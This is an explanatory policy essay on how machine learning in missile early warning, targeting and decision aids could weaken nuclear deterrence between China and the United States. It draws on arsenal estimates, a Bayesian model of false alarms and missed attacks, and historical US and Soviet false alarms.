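# How AI-enabled early warning and targeting could weaken nuclear deterrence between China and the United States

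## What nuclear deterrence between China and the United States rests on

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. China and the United States deter each other only while each government believes that the other could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after the worst nuclear attack it could suffer, an ability strategists call a second-strike capability. Armed forces are starting to use machine learning to detect missiles, search imagery for hidden launchers and advise commanders. Such software could weaken the belief on which deterrence depends if it changed the errors a warning system makes, exposed a hidden missile or misled a leader in a crisis, even if nobody ever gave a machine the authority to launch.

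### Forces that survive and forces that do not

Suppose a country owns twenty nuclear missiles, all in silos (reinforced underground launch tubes) that its rival has located on satellite photographs. The rival aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead, independently of the other, has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. Each silo has a 4 per cent chance of surviving both. On average, fewer than one of the twenty missiles survives, and the chance that none survives is about 44 per cent.

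If the same twenty missiles were on trucks that move between tunnels and back roads, and the rival knew where only ten of them were when it attacked, the other ten would survive, however accurate the warheads. Both forces would appear as twenty missiles in a table of arsenals, but only the trucks give their owner a meaningful second-strike capability. That capability depends on the rival not knowing where all the trucks are. If the owner suspects that the rival can track every truck, the trucks no longer reassure anyone, whether or not the suspicion is correct.

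A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate in any way that matters. People disagree about how much retaliation matters. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Mao Zedong telling the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. By that standard, a handful of surviving missiles is enough. US planners have traditionally set their own forces a harder task, which they call damage limitation. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) describes this as requiring US forces, in effect, to be able to stop an enemy from retaliating after a US first strike.

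The country with silos can avoid losing its missiles through launch on warning, which means launching in retaliation after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads explode. Those warheads then hit empty silos. But leaders must decide quickly and on sensor data alone, since an intercontinental missile arrives in roughly half an hour. If the warning system misses or dismisses a real attack (a false negative, or missed attack), a country that relies on launching its silo missiles in time loses nearly all of them. If the system reports an attack that is not happening (a false positive, or false alarm), that country could start the war it had hoped to deter. The country with missiles on trucks can wait and see in both cases.

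Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first, even in an acute crisis. Two countries that both kept all their nuclear weapons in known silos would have very little of it, because both would know that whoever fired first would come out ahead. In August 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, described a related danger in remarks carried by Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). He worried less about a sudden all-out strike on the United States than about a regional war in which leaders have very little time and one side misreads a military move as preparation for a total attack.

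### The two arsenals in 2026

The best public counts of nuclear forces come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington. The two agree closely, but this is less reassuring than it would be if Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda were not lead authors of both. The figures below are all estimates and combine Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, with Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026).

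| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 620 | 3,700 |
| Of these, deployed on missiles or at bases | perhaps 34 | 1,770 |
| Silo launchers for intercontinental missiles | 343, of which 320 are in three new fields | 400 |
| Road-mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | 132 | none |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 6, with 72 missiles | 14, with room for 280 missiles |
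| Nuclear-capable bombers | 20 | 65 |
| Shorter-range systems | 300 DF-26 missile launchers, about a third with a nuclear role | 200 bombs for fighter aircraft |

The United States has about six times as many warheads as China, and about fifty times as many ready for use. But China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles, though many of them may be empty. The Pentagon's annual China report of December 2025 put the number of loaded silos in China's new fields at more than 100. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) found no widespread loading in imagery from several commercial satellite companies, but they add that it could have happened unobserved. They can reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos, so their own estimate of 620 depends partly on the Pentagon's.

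China's stockpile has more than doubled from the roughly 290 warheads that Zhang gives for 2019, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Its forecasts deserve some caution. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's count for 2020 was in the low 200s. In its 2025 report, the Pentagon said production had slowed, and it has not repeated its 2022 projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

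The two countries also keep their weapons in different places. About 970 of the 1,770 deployed US warheads are on submarines, while China assigns roughly 509 of its 620 warheads to land-based missiles. The United States would therefore be more vulnerable to technology that finds submarines, and China to technology that finds missile-carrying trucks in its interior.

China also stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles, under the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Crews cannot launch a nuclear missile on warning while its warhead is in a mountain depot, so most of the force could do so only after an order to raise the alert. Kristensen and colleagues think there would usually be time for such an order, since an attack would more likely follow a period of tension than come unexpectedly. They also judge that the launchers hidden in tunnels across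 China's mountains already make it impossible for even a large nuclear power to prevent all retaliation.

The Pentagon nonetheless believes China is moving towards launch on warning, which it calls an "early warning counterstrike". It cites the new silos, the quick-firing solid-fuel missiles intended for them, and the growth of China's warning satellites and radars. Chinese missile troops have practised something similar. During an exercise in November 2021, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. The Chinese account did not specify whether the unit's role was nuclear or conventional. Kristensen and colleagues consider such evidence compatible with a plan to disperse and fire quickly in a crisis, without a formal change of posture.

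Precise conventional missiles can also threaten nuclear forces by destroying launchers or radars, and the United States has gone further than China in planning to use them this way on a global scale. The US strategic war plan covers four adversaries, including China. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that a 2019 revision of the plan made non-nuclear weapons "an equal player" alongside nuclear ones. Missile defence adds to China's worry, because an attacker that had destroyed most of China's missiles might hope to intercept the rest. In January 2025, President Trump announced a large expansion of US missile defences under the name Golden Dome.

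Geography offsets some of this. China built its three silo fields beyond the reach of US conventional cruise missiles. In East Asia, Chinese strategists believe their own ships, artillery and non-nuclear missiles are beginning to outpace the American ones, according to Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*. A war would most likely start there too. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) places China's military focus on the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula. China's DF-26 missile, built for those distances, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Analysts use the term entanglement when the same missiles, sensors or command links serve both kinds of mission. An American officer hunting DF-26 launchers in a conventional war could unintentionally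 destroy part of China's nuclear force.

### What each government has declared

Under its declared no-first-use policy, China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. The government's November 2025 arms control white paper repeats this promise and the statement that China keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security". China has never specified how large a minimum force is. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) quotes the white paper as describing a "lean and effective" force with capabilities in early warning and rapid response. Launch on warning requires the same capabilities. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) discusses the white paper alongside the US claim that a third of China's new silos now hold missiles.

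The United States makes no such promise. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review reserved the use of nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks. The Biden administration kept that phrase in 2022 and again rejected no first use, though it set a goal of eventually declaring that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. In March 2026 Colby told senators that the Pentagon planned no new formal posture review because the 2018 declaratory policy was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026).

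A less public review has been under way since. It covers the guidance that tells commanders how to plan for nuclear use, and the Pentagon will not release it to the public, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Colby wants more options for limited nuclear use, which Liang takes to mean more types of short-range, lower-yield weapons. NBC News has reported that the review will also put less emphasis on damage limitation. If so, China would have somewhat less reason to fear a disarming strike but more reason to fear a small nuclear strike. US governments have traditionally refused Chinese requests to acknowledge that each country is vulnerable to the other. Colby came close to acknowledging it in August, when he said that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". In late November, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins,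 2026) reported that Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley had asked the defence secretary to drop the Pentagon's plans immediately.

Outside experts trust China's no-first-use pledge up to a point. Kristensen and colleagues find little evidence that the government has departed from it and expect the threshold for Chinese nuclear use to be high. They also report that Chinese officials have in the past privately reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked China's nuclear forces with conventional ones. The Pentagon's 2024 report judged that Chinese leaders would probably consider using nuclear weapons first if defeat in a war over Taiwan gravely threatened the Communist Party's hold on power. According to the argument in Foreign Affairs, however, Chinese strategists expect the United States to remain the stronger nuclear power, so starting a nuclear exchange would give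 their opponent an advantage. This gives China a self-interested reason to keep its pledge, but that reason is weakest in the case that worries the Pentagon, where China is already losing the conventional war.

Launch on warning could lead a government to break a promise of no first use by mistake. A government that launches in response to a real incoming attack can fairly claim to be retaliating, but if the warning is false, it has used nuclear weapons first while believing that it was retaliating.

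### Why China is building more weapons

Zhang attributes China's nuclear build-up to a change of adversary. In this account, China sized its force in the 1980s against the Soviet Union and stopped building once it could strike back at Soviet cities, which it judged sufficient. That force could barely retaliate against the United States, but this did not matter while relations were friendly. After 2011 Chinese leaders began to see the United States as the main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015–16. Their chief concern was whether it would survive US counterforce weapons and get past US missile defences. The eventual size of the arsenal therefore depends heavily on what the United States builds, presumably including better tools for tracking Chinese launchers.

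Another explanation is that China is expanding its arsenal to gain status and political weight. In an essay discussed in Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, traces the build-up largely to a belief that perceived Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. On this reading, the warheads are meant to lower US confidence in general, so Chinese leaders could not decide when to stop by calculating how many missiles would survive an attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) likewise questioned whether China still holds to its traditionally limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States.

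US officials tend to emphasise coercion. Kadlec (2026) warned in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee that a force of this size and sophistication could give China a range of nuclear options for deterring US intervention and forcing an end to a conflict on its own terms. Some officials go further and speak of China seeking parity. The warhead numbers do not support this claim so far, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the present US stockpile.

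The silos fit all of these accounts, because they give an attacker more targets to hit, impress a rival, and would back up a threat. Low-yield warheads would do more to distinguish between the accounts, because a small, precise weapon for regional use adds little to the survival of the force but considerably expands a government's options for limited nuclear war. The Pentagon assessed in its 2025 report that China is probably pursuing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, but Kristensen and colleagues note that China may already have a lower-yield design, so the evidence for a new ambition is weak. Zhao observes that many Chinese experts and many top officials know little about the government's nuclear strategy, so asking the experts would not settle the question either.

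### Where AI enters

AI poses harder problems in the steps before a nuclear launch decision than in the decision itself. Sensing software helps to determine whether a flash or a radar echo is a missile. Targeting software searches images and signals for launchers and submarines. Decision aids organise information, predict events or recommend actions for a commander. Popular discussion usually starts from an algorithm that decides by itself to launch. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow, and in 2024 China and the United States jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

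Warning centres have used rule-based automation since the Cold War, and it fails differently from newer software. Engineers write the rules themselves. For example, a rule might require the system to raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a set brightness and its computed path ends on national territory. A rule may be bad, but anyone with access to the code can read it and trace why an alarm sounded.

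A machine-learning program derives its rule from many labelled examples instead of having a programmer write it. Developers might give it pictures labelled as missile trucks or ordinary lorries, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. It can pick up patterns that no engineer could have spelled out, but its behaviour is hard to predict on inputs unlike the examples, such as a decoy or an unfamiliar missile.

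Large language models are machine learning systems trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to follow instructions. They can condense a hundred intelligence reports into a page or draft a list of military options, so they are natural candidates for decision aids. They can also make mistakes in fluent, confident prose, which a tired reader may find harder to catch than an odd blip on a screen.

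It is uncertain how far AI has spread into nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to many systems of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. They say the prevailing assumption is that AI does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and has no role in targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. Secrecy makes this assumption hard to check. Saalman, a researcher at SIPRI, searched official documents and technical, media and industry reports for signs of AI in particular systems. The American uses in the survey were mostly diagnostics, maintenance, planning and testing, along with the use of OpenAI's models at the national laboratories. The Chinese equipment listed as having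 AI functions includes radars and early warning platforms, which are more directly involved in nuclear warning. But China publishes far less about its nuclear systems than the United States does, and the evidence for AI in this equipment comes mainly from secondary sources.

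## Missed attacks, false alarms and what machine learning changes

A missile warning system sounds an alarm when a measurement, such as the brightness of a heat source in a satellite image, exceeds a threshold set by its designers. Rocket exhaust is usually brighter than sunlight reflecting off cloud, but a faint launch can resemble a strong reflection. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. Only a better sensor, or better software for interpreting the existing sensor's data, can reduce both errors at once.

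*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how satellites compared each heat source with recorded signatures of Soviet missiles. The armed forces kept the system sensitive so that it would not miss a launch, which also made false alarms common. Between January 1979 and June 1980, command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless signals or changes to the sensors, and 147 more about detections that might have threatened North America. They called in more senior officers four times and never had to bring in the president.

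### When to act on an alarm

The right threshold depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let π be the prior chance of an attack. The cost of a false alarm is the harm a government does by acting when there is no attack, and the cost of a miss is the harm it suffers by failing to act when there is one. To keep the expected harm as low as possible, it should act when

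chance of attack given the evidence × cost of a miss > chance of no attack given the evidence × cost of a false alarm.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after the evidence equal the odds before it, π/(1−π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be during an attack than without one. Substituting and rearranging gives the decision rule:

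likelihood ratio > (1−π)/π × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

The more a state fears missing an attack, the weaker the evidence it will act on, even if its sensors and its opinion of its opponent stay the same. The Soviet Union seems to have had a strong fear of this kind in the early 1980s. In a speech released by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB chairman Yuri Andropov made it the agency's main objective from 1981 "not to miss" an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. Saalman argues that Chinese experts also give particular weight to the risk of missing an attack.

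The harm from an error also depends on the action. Starting bomber engines in response to a false alarm wastes fuel, while launching missiles starts a nuclear war, so a sensible government demands far more evidence for a launch. But a missed attack would do far more harm to a country that relies on launching its silo missiles before they are hit than to one that keeps its missiles on hidden trucks. The country with silos therefore has reason to accept weaker evidence for a launch, even though a launch can't be reversed.

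### An illustrative example

Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without an attack, or about once every three years. These numbers are hypothetical.

Over ten million days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also raise about 9,999 false alarms. Only 990 of the 10,989 alarms, or 9 per cent, would be real, because attacks are so rare that even an accurate sensor would raise more false alarms than real ones.

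A second sensor of the same quality changes the picture, in a way that depends on how officers combine the two.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1 in 1,000 days | 9% |
| Both of two independent sensors | about 2% | 1 in 1,000,000 days | 99% |
| Either of two independent sensors | 0.01% | 1 in 500 days | 5% |
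| Both sensors, with a tenth of false alarms sharing a cause | about 2% | 1 in 10,000 days | 49% |

The US system has long relied on agreement between two physically different kinds of sensor, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars then track the object itself. Hart and Goldwater called this a fundamental feature of the system's design.

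The bottom row of the table shows how much the rule depends on the two sensors failing independently. If they do, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. If a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared source, such as a computer or a piece of software, joint false alarms become about a hundred times more frequent. Similarly, if a tenth of misses have a common cause, the rule of accepting either sensor's alarm misses about 0.1 per cent of attacks instead of 0.01 per cent.

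An alarm from one sensor is 990 times more probable during an attack than when there is none, so its likelihood ratio is 990. If a government considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad, the decision rule requires a ratio above 9,999 before it acts, so it should wait. If it considers a miss twenty times worse, the ratio only has to exceed about 500, so it should act, even though 91 per cent of such alarms are false.

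A crisis has a similar effect because it raises π. If leaders put the chance of an attack today at 1 in 100, they should judge an alarm from the same sensor about 91 per cent likely to be real. If their estimate is too high, they will also overestimate the chance that the alarm is real.

### What machine learning could improve

A trained classifier could reduce both kinds of error because it can weigh many weak clues together, where an engineer's rule might use two or three. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software of this kind for the US Space Force. The software used an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether a track was really a missile. In the example above, a filter that removed nine in ten false alarms without missing any more attacks would raise the chance that an alarm is real from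 9 to about 50 per cent.

Agahi describes two further uses. Software could look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that point to broken equipment, a common cause of past false alarms. It could also connect reports from satellites, radars and other sources faster than analysts can. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans to attempt this. Speed matters because a missile's flight time is fixed. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that faster analysis could leave leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. That is a benefit if they spend the extra minutes checking the warning. These uses are all aims or work in progress, and Agahi reports no measured error rates for them.

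### How a learned classifier could fail

The most basic difficulty is that nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so no classifier can learn from one. Test launches supply some real data. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, expected engineers to supplement those data with simulations for newer or less tested missiles, based on physical models of how rocket fuel burns. Simulations contain only the effects their designers thought to include. A classifier could perform almost perfectly on simulated attacks because it had learned a pattern that appears in the simulations but not in real missiles.

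The same shortage limits testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system misses fewer than 1 attack in 100, engineers would need to test it on about 300 realistic attacks without a miss. To support the 0.01 per cent in the table, they would need about 30,000. Observations of foreign test launches cannot fill this gap, because those launches usually come one or a few at a time, while a large attack would involve many at once.

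Hruby and Miller use the term "brittle failure" for a system that works well until it meets a situation outside its training and then fails badly. A new missile might burn a different fuel, or an attack might begin with explosions that blind some satellites. Older software is also brittle because its rules cannot cover everything, and Hruby and Miller note that machine learning usually covers more conditions if it has enough data. Messmer considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles. A classifier could perform well for years in peacetime and then, in a crisis when leaders most needed it, face a mixture of signals it had never processed.

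A classifier usually attaches a score to its answer, and an officer could easily read 0.99 as a 99 per cent chance of attack. Suppose engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, because realistic proportions would have left it with almost no attacks to learn from. Even if 0.99 is right for that mixture, it corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 99. If the prior chance of attack is 1 in 10,000, the chance given that score is about 1 per cent. Engineers can correct the score if they know the true prior, but nobody knows it for nuclear attack. Neural networks can also give very high scores to inputs that resemble nothing in their training data, and the correction would not fix that.

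An opponent can also cause errors deliberately. In data poisoning, someone slips misleading examples into the training data. Hruby and Miller warn that this is often hard to detect until after the system has made a mistake. In spoofing, someone makes small changes to an input so that the program misclassifies it. In an image, these changes can be too slight for a person to notice. An attacker would want a real missile to look harmless, while a third party hoping to provoke a war would want to cause a false alarm.

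Finally, machine learning could make the two sensors less independent, which would reduce the benefit of having both. Infrared satellites and radars fail in different ways because they measure different things. If engineers train the software for both on the same simulated attacks, or feed both into one program that produces a single assessment (sensor fusion), a flaw in the simulations can affect both at once. The sensors would still measure different things, but their alarms would not be independent, and the system would have moved towards the bottom row of the table. Engineers could reduce this risk by having separate teams build the software for each sensor from separate data, although data on attacks are already scarce.

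Peacetime experience will reveal those of these faults that cause false alarms more readily than those that cause missed attacks. Every alarm in peacetime is false, so engineers can count false alarms and will probably be praised for reducing them, but they have no real attacks against which to count misses. Suppose a new filter cuts false alarms by 90 per cent but lowers the detection rate from 99 to 95 per cent. The warning centre would see far fewer false alarms, but it would not see that the share of attacks it would miss had risen fivefold, from 1 to 5 per cent.

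No one knows how often such failures would occur in practice. Messmer reasons from the general properties of machine learning, as do Hruby and Miller, and neither work reports a trial of a learned classifier in a nuclear warning centre. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) found it hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear use, and expected political tension and poor communication to matter at least as much. The decision rule supports them on this point, because a mistaken alarm is most dangerous when leaders already expect an attack, and that expectation usually comes from something other than the software.

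### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which analyses warning data, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by congressional auditors, confirmed that simulated data in the live warning computers caused the false alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) rejects this familiar version. It says NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular displays. It adds that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

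The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. The alarm ended because officers contacted the radar sites and learned that the radars showed no missiles. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test centre to keep simulations off the live system.

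In a well-known story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was one minute away from telephoning Carter about 2,200 incoming missiles when another call cancelled the warning. Robert Gates, who heard the story from Brzezinski, tells it in his memoirs. The National Security Archive dates it to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association dates it to June 1980, so it is weak evidence of what happened on either night.

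The alarms of June 1980 are much better documented. At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

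The false readings then returned, and the Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. A few minutes later, the Pentagon's command centre displayed 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. Officers held two conferences, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The Strategic Air Command ended its alert 33 minutes after the first reading, according to the timeline in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

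A faulty circuit worth less than 50 cents had caused all this. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the circuit randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same configuration to find the fault, the false numbers reappeared, and the Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. That alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and installed a display that showed its staff what they were sending.

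Hart and Goldwater report that officers recognised the June data as false within minutes because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow the course of a plausible attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The 1979 alarm was harder to recognise as false from the screen because it came from a simulation designed to look like a real attack, so officers depended on the radars.

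### The Soviet and Russian alarms

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough to generate a "missile attack" warning. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months before. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but saw no launch in the satellite's images. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge, told the next command centre that he considered the alarm false. A commission later found that the software had misinterpreted the signal in difficult lighting.

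Petrov doubted the alarm because he thought a surprise attack unlikely despite the tension that autumn, expected a real attack to involve many more missiles, and knew the system was new and prone to errors. Messmer repeats the common view that his decision saved the world from nuclear escalation. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. The alarm had apparently gone up the chain automatically, as others did with some regularity, and officers above Petrov would probably have recognised it as false. If they had believed it, they could at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

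On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Norway to study the upper atmosphere. The radar worked correctly, but Norway's advance notice of the launch had probably never reached its operators. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident, and according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, Russian forces were also on alert for a few minutes. Podvig doubts the briefcase story. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) accepts that the alarm reached Yeltsin but reports that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake and stood down.

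Podvig also recounts a false alarm about a Chinese missile attack. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling higher command. The training data showed an attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. An army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

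### What people contributed, and what nobody can know

In each case, people checked the alarm against something outside the system that produced it. They consulted other sensors, looked at the raw images or asked whether an attack made political sense. After the 1979 and 1980 alarms, US defence secretary Harold Brown told Carter that more false alerts were possible but that such "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action.

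Human checking was slower and less reliable than this suggests. On 3 June 1980 officers had direct sensor data that showed no attack, and NORAD told the Strategic Air Command within about three minutes that all was clear. The incident still lasted half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* attributes the delay to officers who followed their checklists and gave too much weight to a display of random numbers. Officers might do worse with a polished assessment from an AI program, especially if NORAD's staff could not explain how the program reached it.

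Machine learning could also remove some of the clues that helped reveal the false alarm in 1980. The faulty circuit produced nonsense that differed from one command post to another. A classifier trained on simulated attacks would be more likely to make mistakes that resembled an attack, and if every command post received its output, they would all show the same error. The remaining safeguard would be access to sensor data that had not passed through the same software.

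Most of these nights were also politically calm, which helped. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who has studied nuclear accidents, argues that the 1979 and 1980 alarms could have gone worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or an acute crisis in relations. Officers can also run short of time. When a radar wrongly indicated a submarine-launched missile off Oregon in October 1979, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

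Official accounts differ on how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had been close to nuclear war, whereas GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The facts fit both descriptions, since crews started engines and aircraft took off, but nobody moved to launch a weapon. The Soviet alarms of 1978 and 1983, the Russian one of 1995 and the American ones of October 1979, November 1979 and 3 and 6 June 1980 all ended without disaster, but seven good outcomes are weak statistical evidence of safety. If each alarm had a one-in-five chance of leading to disaster, all seven would still end safely about 21 per cent of the time.

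The record contains no evidence about missed attacks, because there has never been a nuclear missile attack. Nobody can say whether people or software would wrongly dismiss a real warning more often. The habits that ended the false alarms could make people more likely to dismiss a real attack. Podvig found that Soviet operators widely regarded their warning system as unreliable and tended to interpret ambiguous signals as malfunctions, which prevented trouble as long as there was no attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether American controllers, who had handled the false data well, could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of false data. An enemy might create such a burst on purpose.

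Petrov's reasoning has a similar limit. He was right that the United States would not begin an all-out war with a handful of missiles, and a program could learn the same rule. But the Pentagon now wants more options for limited nuclear use, and US officials suspect China of developing low-yield weapons of its own. An attack with five missiles is more plausible than it was in 1983, and an officer who reasoned as Petrov did could mistake a real one for a false alarm.

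## Lora Saalman and the Chinese fear of a missed attack

A government that fears a missed attack more than a false alarm will act on weaker evidence. Lora Saalman argues that Chinese analysts tend to fear a missed attack more, and American analysts a false alarm. Saalman, an American with a doctorate from Tsinghua University, reads Chinese engineering journals as well as the policy literature. She first set out the contrast in *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman 2018), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 2018. The article was based on a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings, mostly by engineers at universities, military academies and state weapons institutes.

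The American fear of false alarms is easy to illustrate. In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2017), which the *Bulletin* also published, Kania opens with Stanislav Petrov's false alarm of 1983 and asks what a more trusting officer would have done. Messmer wrote in 2025 that false positives preoccupy nuclear analysts. The evidence that Chinese experts worry more about a missed attack depends much more on Saalman's reading of her sources.

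### The steps of the argument

Saalman (2019) restated the argument in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume of essays that grew out of a workshop in Beijing. American analysts often worry that a warning system will raise a false alarm, either by accident or because someone triggered it on purpose. Chinese analysts are much more concerned that their systems will miss a fast, stealthy and precise strike, leaving China no chance to counter it. Saalman finds the same concern in Russia.

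Saalman traces the Chinese worry to doubts about China's own warning systems and a high opinion of American weapons. Beliefs about American intentions add to it. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review proposed low-yield nuclear missiles for submarines, largely in response to Russia, but Saalman thinks the proposal stirred a long-standing Chinese fear of nuclear coercion.

A state that expects a surprise attack wants to detect it sooner and respond faster. Machine learning could help with both, so Saalman expects China to build more of it into its forces. China's 2015 military strategy called for "rapid response". The 2019 defence white paper left the phrase out, though Saalman still found the idea in technical writing, and the government used the phrase again in its November 2025 arms control white paper.

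Saalman concluded that if China automates more of its warning and command systems to avoid missing an attack, it could increase the risk of responding to one that is not happening. She noted that Chinese technical writings rarely if ever discussed keeping a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve what the machine proposes.

This last step isn't automatic, and Saalman doesn't claim it is. She accepts that better reconnaissance and more reliable equipment could calm Chinese fears, because a government that trusts its sensors and expects its missiles to survive has less reason to hurry. In her account, the danger arises when a government that firmly expects a surprise attack uses the technology.

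### Which attacks China might miss

A long-range ballistic missile is comparatively easy to detect. Its engines burn for minutes in view of infrared satellites, and it then climbs high enough for distant radars to detect it. The weapons in Saalman's account mostly stay lower. A radar on the ground cannot detect targets below the horizon, so a lower target gets closer before the radar can detect it. For a radar at sea level, the distance at which a target comes into view is √(2Rh + h²), where h is the target's height and R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 kilometres. The figures below use round numbers for height and speed, and ignore hills and the slight bending of radar waves.

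| Weapon | Assumed height and speed | Distance when radar can first see it | Time until it reaches the radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile warhead | 1,000 km, 6 km per second | 3,700 km | 10 minutes |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | 40 km, 3 km per second | 715 km | 4 minutes |
| Cruise missile | 50 m, 0.25 km per second | 25 km | under 2 minutes |

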